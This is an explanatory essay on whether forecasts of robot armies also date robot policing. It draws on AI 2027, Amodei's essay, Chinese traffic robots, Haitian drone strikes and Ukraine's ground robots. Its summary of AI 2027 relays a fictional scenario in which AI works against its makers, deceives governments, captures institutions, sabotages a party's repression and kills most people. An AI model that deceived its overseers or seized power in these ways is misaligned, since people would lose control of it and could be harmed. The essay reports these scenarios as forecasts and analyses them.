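# Robot armies and robot police: whether forecasts for one hold for the other

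## What would it mean for armies and police to be automated on one timeline?

A state relies on people to use force in its name, with an army to fight other states and organised armed groups and police to keep order at home. Drones already attack vehicles at the front line and film demonstrations. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to do much more of both kinds of work, but the forecasts that give dates are mostly about soldiers.

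Mark Milley, a retired US Army general, said at a public event in 2024 that he expected intelligent robots and autonomous systems to make up perhaps 25 to 33 per cent of US forces within 10 to 15 years, according to OECD's *Milley predicts AI-powered robots will form one-third of US military* (2024). AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is far bolder. In one of its endings, special economic zones in the United States and China produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, during an arms race between the two countries.

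Even if a date of this kind proved right for armies, robots might not replace the police by then. Soldiers and police use force to do different things, under different rules, and "replace" covers several events that need not happen in the same year. The argument for a shared date is that a machine that can find its target under fire seems more than capable of patrolling a shopping centre, and a factory that builds military robots could presumably build police robots too.

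### The terms

A robot army, as the term is used here, means armed machines, on the ground or in the air, that do most of the fighting human soldiers now do. This is a high bar. Milley's forecast points to some year between 2034 and 2039, and even if it comes true to the letter, a force that is one-third robots might still leave most of the fighting to people. (It might also not, if the robots are the third that goes to the front.)

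Robotic policing means the use of machines to keep public order inside a country, from patrol to the use of force, whoever owns the machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that both police and military forces can carry out law enforcement, and that human-rights law and domestic law mainly govern the force they use when they do. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) likewise count soldiers as law enforcement officials when they exercise police powers. Using an army drone to drop tear gas on a protest is therefore robotic policing.

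Human enforcers are the soldiers, police and guards a government now depends on to carry out its orders by force. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is one of them, even if he sits a hundred kilometres from the crowd, because the drone does nothing if he puts down the controls.

Police work is too varied for a single forecast. It helps to split it into five tasks, from the easiest for a machine to the hardest:

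1. **Watching.** A camera drone circles a football ground on match day and picks out a fight in the car park.
2. **Directing and warning.** After a gas leak, a machine blocks the street and tells drivers to turn round.
3. **Dispersing a crowd with less-lethal force**, which is force meant to stop or disperse people without killing them, such as tear gas, electric shock or rubber bullets. Several hundred people stay on a bridge after an order to leave, some of them throw bottles, and the police fire tear gas.
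4. **Detaining a person.** A drunk man outside a bar has hit a stranger and struggles while an officer tries to handcuff him.
5. **Using lethal force lawfully.** A man with a knife runs at a passer-by, and an officer has perhaps two seconds to decide whether to shoot.

The ranking orders tasks by how hard they are to do well. Watching requires sensors and software that can tell a fight from an embrace. Directing works only if people do what the machine tells them. From the third task on, a mistake can injure someone. Detention adds physical contact, since the machine has to hold a struggling person firmly enough to prevent escape without breaking his arm.

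Although a machine can pull a trigger more easily than it can close a handcuff, lethal force is at the bottom of the list because the machine must also judge whether shooting is lawful. Under the United Nations principles, officers may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. They must also identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time for the person to heed it, unless the warning would itself endanger someone or would plainly be pointless. Other places in the ranking are debatable, such as whether a crowd is really easier to handle than one drunk person. Even so, "robots will replace the police by 2035" is at least five forecasts, and some could come true decades before others.

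The rules on force differ as well. Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters. Under the human-rights rules for law enforcement, police may use only the force that a particular person's conduct makes necessary, and only in proportion to it. In a 2013 report on the two sets of rules, the ICRC sums up the police rules as a duty to "capture rather than kill" a suspect unless he poses an imminent threat to life. The law of armed conflict applies only in armed conflict, so a machine on the street in a country at peace has to meet the police standard. In a civil war, it can be unclear which rules apply, and the same report gives the example of fighters who hide among rioting civilians.

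### Four dates in one

"When robots take over" can refer to four dates. The capability date is when a machine can do the task reliably. The stock date is when enough such machines exist to do the task across a country. The permission date is when the law allows machines to do the task, or when someone gives an order that people obey in place of the law. The adoption date is when those in charge choose machines over people for the task.

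A task passes to machines only when all four dates have come, so the handover falls on the latest of them. If C, S, P and A are the four dates for one task in one country, the handover date is

H = max(C, S, P, A).

This scheme is a simplified way to organize the question and does not come from a published model. The dates affect one another. A ministry that decides to use machines will order them, which brings the stock date forward, and a parliament may withhold permission until trials show that the machine works. Someone also has to set the standard for "reliably", and a police force may have to set it higher than an army does.

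Under the formula, a forecast of only robots' abilities, or only the output of robot factories, gives the earliest possible year for the handover. Treating that year as the expected one assumes that law and choice will have been settled by then. Uncertainty makes the error worse, because a delay in any of the four dates can delay the handover, while an early arrival brings it forward only if that date would otherwise have been the last.

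The stock date is the one that armies and police are most likely to share, because if general-purpose robots become plentiful, they will become plentiful for the defence ministry and the interior ministry at about the same time. RethinkX, a think tank that advocates robot labour, argues that a humanoid robot can change jobs through a software update, so a country with millions of them in its warehouses already has a reserve for security and combat work. RethinkX adds that the robots would need "the right equipment", and new software would not give a warehouse robot armour, a tear-gas launcher or the legal authority to use one. A large output of robots also doesn't guarantee a large army or police force. In AI 2027, most new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity, and weapons and consumer goods share the rest.

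An invented example shows how little this settles. Suppose a country's army wants machines to hold a stretch of front line, and its police want machines to disperse crowds with tear gas. Machines can do both tasks reliably from 2031, and by 2033 the same factories have built enough for both. The army has had legal authority since 2029, and its generals come to prefer machines to infantry in 2032. The police need a new statute, which parliament passes in 2038 after years of argument. The police chiefs, who already have trained officers on the payroll, don't switch to machines until 2041.

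| Invented example | Capability | Stock | Permission | Adoption | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army: holding a front line | 2031 | 2033 | 2029 | 2032 | **2033** |
| Police: dispersing a crowd | 2031 | 2033 | 2038 | 2041 | **2041** |

The last obstacle to automating the army is manufacturing enough robots, and machines take over from soldiers in 2033. The police are automated eight years later, although suitable robots have been available all that time.

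If the factories run ahead of plan and the stock date moves up to 2031, the army's handover moves up to 2032, the year the generals make their choice. The police date stays the same. In this country, news of faster robot production would therefore be a good reason to revise a forecast about soldiers, but not one about riot police.

A political shock has the opposite effect. Suppose, starting from the original table, that a president declares an emergency in 2034 and orders the police to use the machines at once, and the police obey. Permission and adoption both move up to 2034, and the gap shrinks from eight years to one. If the same country's generals distrust robots and hold out until 2037, the police change over first, even though the machines are the same in each version.

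### Why it matters who goes first

Governments have so far needed people who are willing to use force for them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power" and describes people's reluctance to follow illegal orders as historically one of the crucial checks on power. The law also relies on that reluctance, and assumes that whoever receives an order can refuse it. The United Nations principles bar governments from punishing officials who refuse an order to use force that would breach the principles. Officials also cannot defend themselves by saying they were following orders if they knew that an order leading to death or serious injury was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it.

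On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* uses the episode as its example of how commanders can check a leader's power by refusing orders. It says that various commanders did so, which "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". That is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and Yoon also faced other obstacles. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* stresses the lawmakers and citizens who barricaded the building, the Assembly's vote against martial law within two and a half hours, and the courts, which removed Yoon from office and in February 2026 sentenced him to life imprisonment, a judgment then under appeal.

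Not everyone refused. According to Newsday, the Constitutional Court found that the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, had carried out Yoon's orders although he clearly knew they were unlawful. The criminal court gave him 12 years. Some soldiers were better protection that night than the head of the police, so human refusal is a real but inconsistent check that depends on who gets the order.

A machine that simply follows instructions would remove even the patchy check that human refusal provides. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2026 that soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful command, whereas a very small group, or even one leader, could in theory control an army of 10 million drones (Business Today, 2026). Forethought has a similar worry about what it calls punitive law enforcement, where it expects that AI may leave nobody to refuse or delay an order.

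Machines can be built to refuse orders. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. They compare this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, in a passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. But a government that buys robots to replace officers who might disobey is unlikely to order robots that can refuse. Forethought observed in 2025 that military AI systems were designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for whether those instructions were legal.

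It would therefore be a mistake to forecast a single date for "robots with guns". A ruler with robot soldiers and human police might be able to seize a parliament. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those could keep other forces from stepping in. But he would still need people willing to arrest the opposition and clear the squares every day afterwards. A ruler with robot police and human soldiers could do this without anyone's consent, but he would have to hope that army officers didn't intervene.

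## What do the published forecasts date, and do they mention police?

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), production reaches a million robots a month after a series of earlier events, and the date depends on each of them. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 the company has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers, and by August it has one that can do the work of its best researchers. In October someone leaks a memo with signs that the newest model is working against its makers. A committee of company managers and government officials then votes on whether to keep using the model, and the story splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

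Both endings reach superintelligence, which the authors define as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In both, robots and weapons are produced very quickly.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| First robots built for war | During 2028 | May 2028 |
| A million new robots a month | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 (projected) |
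| Time from superintelligence to that output | About 12 months | About 2–3 months |
| Deal that ends the arms race | 2029 | July 2028 |

### How firm are the dates in *AI 2027*?

The lag after superintelligence is more useful than the calendar dates in *AI 2027*, because its authors never held those dates firmly. According to notes they added later, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the programmer-level AI that the story has in March 2027. They also thought AI might plausibly advance five times more slowly than in the story, so that the progress of 2027 would take five years. In July 2025 they pushed their median for the programmer-level AI back by 18 months and said that more updates were coming. If every date in the race ending were 18 months later,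 superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 and the factories would reach a million robots a month in mid-2030.

The lag is also uncertain, since it is a year in one ending and two or three months in the other. Part of the difference is that in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain begins converting car factories in February 2028, two months before superintelligence, with an AI that already beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Counted from February, the build-up takes four or five months. So a country might not have to wait for superintelligence in the strict sense before it starts mass-producing robots.

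The production figures deserve some suspicion. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the roughly one million cars that the United States builds each month, and estimate that converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They then project a million a month by the middle of the year without showing where the other 900,000 come from. They concede that no industry has ever converted its assembly lines this fast, but argue that superintelligences would run the whole process, phoning every supplier and telling each worker which part to fit where. They put the conversion in their story at about five times the speed at which car plants switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain. At the wartime pace, the twelve months in the race ending would become about five years.

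"Robot" is also used broadly. In the slowdown ending, the million robots include humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and according to a footnote, many are really stationary machine tools. Most go to factories and building sites. The ones for war are "drones and missiles of many shapes and sizes". In the race ending, by 2029 the two countries have insect-sized drones that can poison infantry and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. These would be terrifying weapons, but an insect-sized drone can't do police work that involves physically restraining someone.

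It is also doubtful whether the slowdown ending contains a robot army in the sense used here. Its machines in May 2028 are far more advanced than human armies but much fewer, and they never fight, because the two countries agree on a treaty two months later. The race ending comes closer, since by late 2029 everyone in it knows that the machines would completely overpower humanity if they turned on people. That puts a robot army about two years after superintelligence, much later than the headline figure of a million robots a month implies.

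### Who keeps order at home?

Fear of a foreign rival drives the military build-up in both endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI convinces the US military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. In the slowdown ending, the president picks a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose". Neither ending mentions police or shows a government sending robots to control a crowd.

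In the story, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027 only a quarter of the public approves of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove, and the leaked memo turns opinion further against it. Later, AIs working in government manage the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced, and political resistance fails because the AIs have captured the institutions through which people might resist. In the race ending, machines use force on civilians only in 2030, when the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and drones hunt down survivors. No government orders the killing, and it is not meant to keep public order.

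A government whose citizens are that contented has little use for robot riot police. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence would be very good at keeping people happy, or at least quiet, so the lack of police in the scenario may be less of an oversight than it looks. If that assumption is too optimistic, 2029 would probably look different, with millions of robots, many unemployed people and a public that had already turned against AI two years earlier.

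The slowdown ending does automate watching, the easiest of the five policing tasks, about a year after superintelligence. In 2029 the US government runs a superintelligent surveillance system "which some would call dystopian", although it mostly keeps to fighting real crime. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests grow into a bloodless coup, with help from drones. By then the Party has evidently handed enough of its repression to AI for the AI to sabotage it. The ending leaves open whether that means robots in the street or software supporting human officers.

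Kokotajlo and colleagues' appendix on power grabs comes closest to giving an order in which armies and internal security would be automated. They think a military coup is the easiest kind to imagine, because once an AI-run army is stronger than the human one, whoever controls it no longer has to care what human soldiers are willing to fight for. After taking over, the new dictator could acquire "a fully loyal AI security service" and stop relying on people who might betray him. The robot army comes first and the automated security service second, but the appendix dates neither. This order applies to someone who still has to seize power. A president or party already in office could begin with the security service, and the appendix gives no reason why they wouldn't.

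The slowdown ending also gives enough detail to estimate part of a police date. By May 2028 its robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement, so some could presumably close a handcuff. But they are in short supply, and "the Pentagon gets first priority". Robots become commonplace in 2029. A police force might therefore have machines with the physical skill by mid-2028 and enough of them in 2029, perhaps a year after the army gets its first ones. The scenario gives no basis for estimating the other two of the four dates, permission and adoption.

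Even the capability date is optimistic for robot police. The new robots are smarter than humans only while large AIs in data centres control them over the internet. When they lose the connection, they fall back on smaller AIs in their own bodies, which can manage most simple jobs. A robot that loses its connection in a warehouse can put down the box it is carrying, but one that loses it halfway through an arrest is still holding a frightened person.

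### One swarm for both jobs

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei makes the link between war and repression that *AI 2027* mostly leaves out. He published the essay, which is about AI's dangers, on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI and all coordinated across the world by an even more powerful one. He believes such a swarm could be "an unbeatable army", capable of "defeating any military in the world and suppressing dissent within a country". It would suppress dissent by following every citizen around.

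Amodei dates "powerful AI" but not the swarm. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do any work a person could do through a computer. He writes that it could be as little as one to two years away or considerably further off, and that there is a very strong chance of it within the next few years. The earliest date this allows is 2027. Somebody would then still have to design the drones, build millions of them and launch them. Amodei expects AI to speed up their manufacture but doesn't estimate how long this would take. Citing the essay as a forecast of robot police in 2027 would therefore be a misreading. He also warns that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

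At home, the swarm has few duties. It watches people by following them, and because the drones are armed, every citizen would live with the possibility of being killed. Amodei describes no arrests, warnings or tear gas. A government that doesn't care about the law can go straight from watching people to threatening their lives, skipping the difficult policing tasks in between. This would be robotic policing only in the loosest sense, but it might be enough to keep people off the streets.

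Amodei considers it possible that someone could take over a country with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, without drones. He thinks a powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who have never said so openly. The list by itself would probably achieve less than this implies, because someone still has to arrest the people on it, and Amodei himself counts the need for people to do such work as a limit on today's autocracies.

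He therefore gives two kinds of motive for building drones. Countries want them to defeat other countries or to defend themselves, and he says drones have been key to defending Ukraine. Rulers may also want them because drones don't refuse orders. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which he says already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, but he also worries about democracies. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop the army and the intelligence services from turning on the population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. He claims that very advanced AI would allow one force to do both jobs, but he offers no evidence from any existing drone unit.

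### What counts as a robot police officer?

Few forecasts of robot police give dates, and those that do measure different things. Dubai's police announced in 2017 that robots should make up a quarter of the force by 2030. Like Mark Milley's forecast for the US military, this gives a share of the force without specifying which tasks the robots would do. A robot that takes crime reports at a counter could count towards the quarter, and so could one that makes arrests.

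Ivan Sun, a criminologist at the University of Delaware, was much more specific about tasks in 2026, when he gave a talk called "Robot Cops on Patrol" to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Phoenix. The British broadcaster LBC quotes him as saying that the use of force and high-speed chases are "coming up". He said that in a robbery, robots could take control of the scene and chase a suspect for five miles without getting tired. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reports that he expects that by 2031 humanoid robots will be able to recognise suspects by their faces, track them down and even arrest them.

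News reports give different dates for Sun's forecast. According to Asianet Newsable, he expects robots that look like human officers to start patrolling within five years. According to GB News' *Robocops who can survive shootings could be fighting crime within two years*, he expects AI-powered robots on the streets within two years, able to tell from 200 metres away whether someone is carrying a weapon. Sun may have given an early date for patrols and a later one for arrests, and the reports may have confused the two. They present the forecast as a list of things robots "could" do, with no estimate of how many police forces would buy them, so at most it dates when robots will be able to do police work. 2031 is also an ambitious date for detention, the fourth of the five tasks.

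The motive for robot police differs from those in the military scenarios. LBC connects the idea to a worldwide shortage of officers, and Asianet Newsable adds higher crime rates and organised crime. A police chief who can't fill vacancies wants extra help and isn't racing a rival force. The chief may be happy with a machine that does the dull parts of a patrol while an officer does the rest.

Some forecasters who look at police jobs directly expect much less. *Law Enforcement*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, collects predictions of how police employment will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035, compared with 2025. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the site's professional forecasters, comments that AI will help with investigations, paperwork and surveillance without reducing the workforce, and that physical intervention is unlikely to be automated in that period. Another commenter writes that there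 is "no way our society would be okay with automated police officers", and expects AI to make society less stable over the next decade, partly through job losses.

Police employment is a better measure of replacement than the arrival of the first patrol robot. If a city buys fifty robots and keeps all its officers, Sun's forecast can come true while the number of officers stays the same. But employment can also mislead. A city might cut its police for lack of money without using any robots, or it might let drones do most of its watching and move the officers to other work.

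Sun and Saloky disagree about detention. Sun expects robots that can arrest people by 2031, while Saloky doubts that machines will take over physical intervention even by 2035. *AI 2027* would support Sun on dexterity, but only if superintelligence arrives first and designs the robots. Someone who expects this by 2030 has a reason to take Sun's date seriously that doesn't appear in the news reports of his talk. Otherwise, the date rests on the word of one criminologist, who specialises in police work, not robotics.

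Europol, the European Union's police agency, has a scenario for 2035 in which robots create work for the police. According to The Verge's *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (2025), it includes care robots that groom children, terrorist drone attacks and "bot-bashing" rioters. The scenario is an exercise in imagination, and 2035 is its planning horizon. In it, a crowd might gather because of the robots, a possibility that Sun's example of a tireless pursuer doesn't cover. Sending police robots to such a riot would give the crowd more targets.

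## What robots are armies and police using in 2026?

No police robot known to be in service in 2026 can make the arrests that Ivan Sun expects robots to make by 2031. The best-documented ones stand at road junctions in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and ask e-bike riders to put on helmets. Ukraine's army sends out ground robots about a thousand times a day, mostly to carry supplies, and both Ukraine and Russia kill with drones. Police work can involve armed machines too. In Haiti, a government task force has killed more than a thousand people with explosive drones in a campaign against criminal gangs.

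### Traffic duty in China

Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 T2 robots, made by the local company SUPCON Information, on duty around West Lake, a tourist area, on 1 May 2026, in time for the holiday crowds. Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes a wheeled machine, 1.88 metres tall and weighing 98 kilograms, with cameras, radar and jointed arms. It can spot riders without helmets, e-bikes with passengers, vehicles that stop over the line and pedestrians who cross against the lights. It then gives a polite spoken warning. It also makes a traffic officer's hand signals in time with the lights and answers questions about parking. It has no gun and can't arrest anyone.

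The robots do much of this on their own. Cao Hui, who heads SUPCON's centre for unmanned systems, told Reuters that they work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control and move between fixed positions at the junction. The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* gives a shorter working day of eight to nine hours. Police monitor and dispatch the robots from a central platform. When a robot detects a violation, it records the scene and sends the file to the traffic police, where a person decides what to do, according to The Next Web. A cyclist who ignores the warning can ride on, though the police may contact him later.

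SUPCON says its 15 robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings by August, or about a hundred per robot per day. The company also says they helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of stopping over the line by more than 40 per cent. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the traffic police did not answer its questions. SUPCON claims that the robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has published an independent audit. If the claim means that up to one warning in twenty is wrong, each robot could issue about five mistaken warnings a day. Such mistakes do little harm when the robot only gives a polite reminder, but they would be serious if it fired tear gas.

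The robots were supposed to keep people moving, but in the first days crowds gathered on streets and crossings to film them, according to The Independent's *China deploys country’s first robot police squad* (2026). Some of the improvement in road behaviour may also come from the robots' novelty and fade as people get used to them.

SUPCON counted nearly 50 of its robots in about eight cities in August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. *China's Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings* (Jungco, 2026) reports similar machines in Kashgar, in the far west, and Ordos, in the north. Even 200 would be a tiny number for China, and policing may not be the main reason for the growth. The Next Web points out that Chinese robot makers have struggled to find buyers outside laboratories and that city contracts are among the few that pay. A city may be buying robots partly to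 support a local industry and show it off to tourists.

Shenzhen, in the south, gives its machines slightly more independence. In March 2026 a humanoid in police uniform was directing traffic at a busy junction in the city's Longgang district with no officer present, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). It blows a whistle at offenders and then gestures to correct them. The authorities plan to have robots help with drunk-driving checks, accident scenes and collecting evidence. Drunk-driving checks would bring robots closer to confrontation than their current work does, since some drivers will refuse to cooperate, but the plan is for the robots to assist.

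In September 2026, NDTV Profit (2026) reported that the Bantian area, also in Longgang, had opened a robot-powered police station. Its equipment includes humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol cars. The humanoids have reportedly joined officers on foot patrol in shopping areas, filming their surroundings and helping with routine tasks. One of them would be little use in a fight, because it is 1.38 metres tall, roughly the height of a ten-year-old, and weighs about 40 kilograms.

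The claims that Bantian's machines patrol on their own and detect suspicious behaviour come partly from social-media posts. The authorities say the robots are there to assist officers and free them for more important cases. NDTV Profit gives no count of the machines and no sign that any of them can use force. It also reports that Wuhu, a city in Anhui province, has tested or deployed a humanoid called the R001 to direct traffic and warn road users.

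Border guards have similar plans. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, won a $37 million government contract to supply its Walker S2 humanoids to a crossing in Guangxi, on the border with Vietnam. In late 2025, IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public* said the robots were about to start work. Some would guide queues, direct vehicles, answer travellers' questions, patrol corridors and alert an official if someone needed to intervene. Others would check container numbers and seals. The contract and the announcement are weaker evidence of use than robots already at work would be.

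Chinese companies showed more aggressive machines at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), a brief AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes humanoids designed for military and police use, including riot control. The exhibits show that companies think there is a market for riot robots, but not that the robots can stay upright when people throw stones at them.

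### Tear gas and explosives by remote control

Police and soldiers have already used human-piloted drones to drop tear gas on protesters. Israeli forces did this to Palestinians at the Gaza fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did it in February 2024 to farmers trying to march to Delhi. The drones let police reach people behind the front row without walking into the crowd. A person still decided when to release the gas, so the drone replaced only the officer's launcher.

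Haiti has gone much further. On 1 March 2025 a task force created by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé began to attack gangs with quadcopters carrying explosives, mostly in Port-au-Prince, the capital. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) describes the task force as made up of Haitian police officers and members of a foreign private military company. The company, Vectus Global, is headed by Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL. *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), a report from Port-au-Prince by the Italian news site Il Post, puts the number of foreign contractors at almost 200.

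Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) gives the most complete count of the dead. It found that 141 drone operations killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, an average of 8.8 deaths per operation. Il Post notes that a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one person, and suggests that the difference may be because Haiti's gangs live in packed neighbourhoods, while the front in Ukraine has empty ground. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang leader was about to hand out presents to children for his birthday. It killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12.

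Human Rights Watch counted at least 43 adults and 17 children among the dead who were not gang members, about 5 per cent, which is probably too low. RTVE's *El terror en Haití también cae del cielo* (2026) reports that the United Nations identified 16 per cent of the dead and injured as people outside any group, in all anti-gang operations by the security forces, on the ground and from the air, over roughly the same period. The UN figure does not separate drone strikes from other operations. The UN counted 3,497 deaths in total, so if the two counts are compatible, drones caused about a third of the killing. Remote-controlled drones had become a main weapon of the Haitian campaign within a year.

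The harm to bystanders then seems to have fallen. The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) from BINUH, the UN office in the country, found that explosive drones killed or injured at least 69 residents from January to March 2026, not counting gang members. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports nine for April to June, six of them children. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports that the drones killed at least four people and injured ten from July to September, though it is unclear whether this includes gang members. Il Post reports that the strikes have slowed because gangs left some of the central districts that the task force attacked most often.

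The fall may not last. Troops from El Salvador arrived in late October with explosive drones of their own, and three soldiers died in an accident while handling one. The Gang Suppression Force, an international force that the UN Security Council authorised, says it uses drones only for reconnaissance.

UN officials and Human Rights Watch have judged the strikes by the rules for police. In October 2025, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said most of them were "likely unlawful under international human rights law" (UNOG, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Oral update*). By his count, drones had killed at least 559 people by mid-September.

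In 2026, his office concluded that some or even most of the drone strikes and helicopter attacks could be described as targeted killings, because the attackers seemed to have chosen particular people in advance and set out to kill them. Internazionale's *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (2026) quotes the office's view that the only aim of a police operation against an individual "should be their arrest and detention". No Haitian court or prosecutor appeared to have opened an investigation, according to UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report*.

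Human Rights Watch calls the strikes apparently unlawful and thinks at least some were deliberate extrajudicial killings. Its researchers studied seven videos of drones attacking vehicles and people. Some of the people were armed, but none seemed to be committing violence or threatening anyone's life at the time. A soldier in a war could lawfully attack an armed enemy in that situation, but a police officer could not. Haitian officials have not indicated that the strikes responded to an immediate threat to life.

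A person appears to have controlled each of these attacks. Human Rights Watch describes operators who watch live video and control both the flight and the weapon. Il Post says the pilot wears a headset and sees through the drone's camera until the drone explodes. There is no evidence that software chose whom to kill, but the public record doesn't show who did. Human Rights Watch has asked the authorities who commands the strikes and what part the contractors play. The prime minister, the police and Vectus Global did not respond to its questions.

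The task force's strikes in Haiti, carried out with human-piloted drones, are a small version of the step from watching people to threatening their lives that Amodei imagines a swarm taking. The task force did not need a machine that could calm a crowd or hold a suspect. It also did not wait for a law that clearly allowed the strikes, so in terms of the four dates, permission came as an order that people obeyed. Human Rights Watch knows of no other place where a government has repeatedly used explosive quadcopters for law enforcement. One case is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that lethal machines need not come last in policing.

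Drone strikes have killed gang members but have not given the police control of the streets. Diego da Rin, who studies Haiti for the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told RTVE that the drones put the gangs on the defensive and frightened them, but also frightened almost three million people who live under the gangs. He said the strikes had not led to the real recovery of territory. A clergyman told Il Post that drones had since helped the police take an important mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the capital. But he doubted there were enough soldiers and police to stay and guard the neighbourhoods they had recently taken. Gang members had already crept back into Bel Air and La Saline by September.

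### Ukraine's supply robots and fighting robots

The armies fighting in Ukraine use far more machines. Ukraine built about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, according to Andreas Urbanski's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts drone production that year at nearly 5 million. Both armies blow up thousands of remotely piloted drones every month.

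Ground robots are newer. They completed 31,398 missions for Ukraine in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry data reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority were supply runs. Small Russian attack drones have made it too dangerous to drive trucks near the front, so low, slow robots carry ammunition and food instead. Units earn points toward equipment for each successful mission they log, so some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

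Robots' share of the work depends heavily on the task and the place. In November 2025 the BBC reported that robots were delivering up to 90 per cent of supplies to Ukrainian front-line positions around the eastern city of Pokrovsk. But ground robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). That share is very low given that using a robot spares stretcher-bearers from great danger, but a wounded soldier may need treatment on the way, and a robot that gets stuck leaves him alone in the open.

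Some ground robots fight. The Ukrainian army says that in late 2025 a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days with no soldiers there. Kirichenko (2026) notes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that the robot was under remote control and that someone had to service and reload it every 48 hours.

In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones whose pilot was miles away. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the Ukrainian unit responsible, told CNN that it was the first time machines had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) call this claim hard to corroborate in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. Zinkevych also said that the current goal was to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026. No published figure shows whether his unit is close to that.

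The largest reported attack by ground robots took place near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, apparently on 28 October 2026. Russian sources say that Ukraine sent 28 robots, 20 with grenade launchers and 8 with explosive charges, and that Russian drones stopped them all. Ukraine had not confirmed the attack by early November, and the Russians have an interest in reporting that it failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) also stresses that such an attack is hard to run, because each operator looks through a camera close to the ground and the team has to keep its radio links while the enemy tries to break them.

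Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. Haiti's police have a similar problem holding the neighbourhoods they clear. A machine can make a place too dangerous for the enemy, but people still have to search the houses and stay there. Ukraine is therefore far from having a robot army in the sense used here, even though drones now shape most of what happens at the front.

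### How much do the machines decide?

Ukraine's robots have begun to act without an operator, starting with driving. One recently drove almost 20 kilometres on a combat mission with nobody steering, according to UA.News. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, so the robot followed a known path and avoided obstacles. It could also keep going if it lost its connection, which is useful where the enemy jams radio signals.

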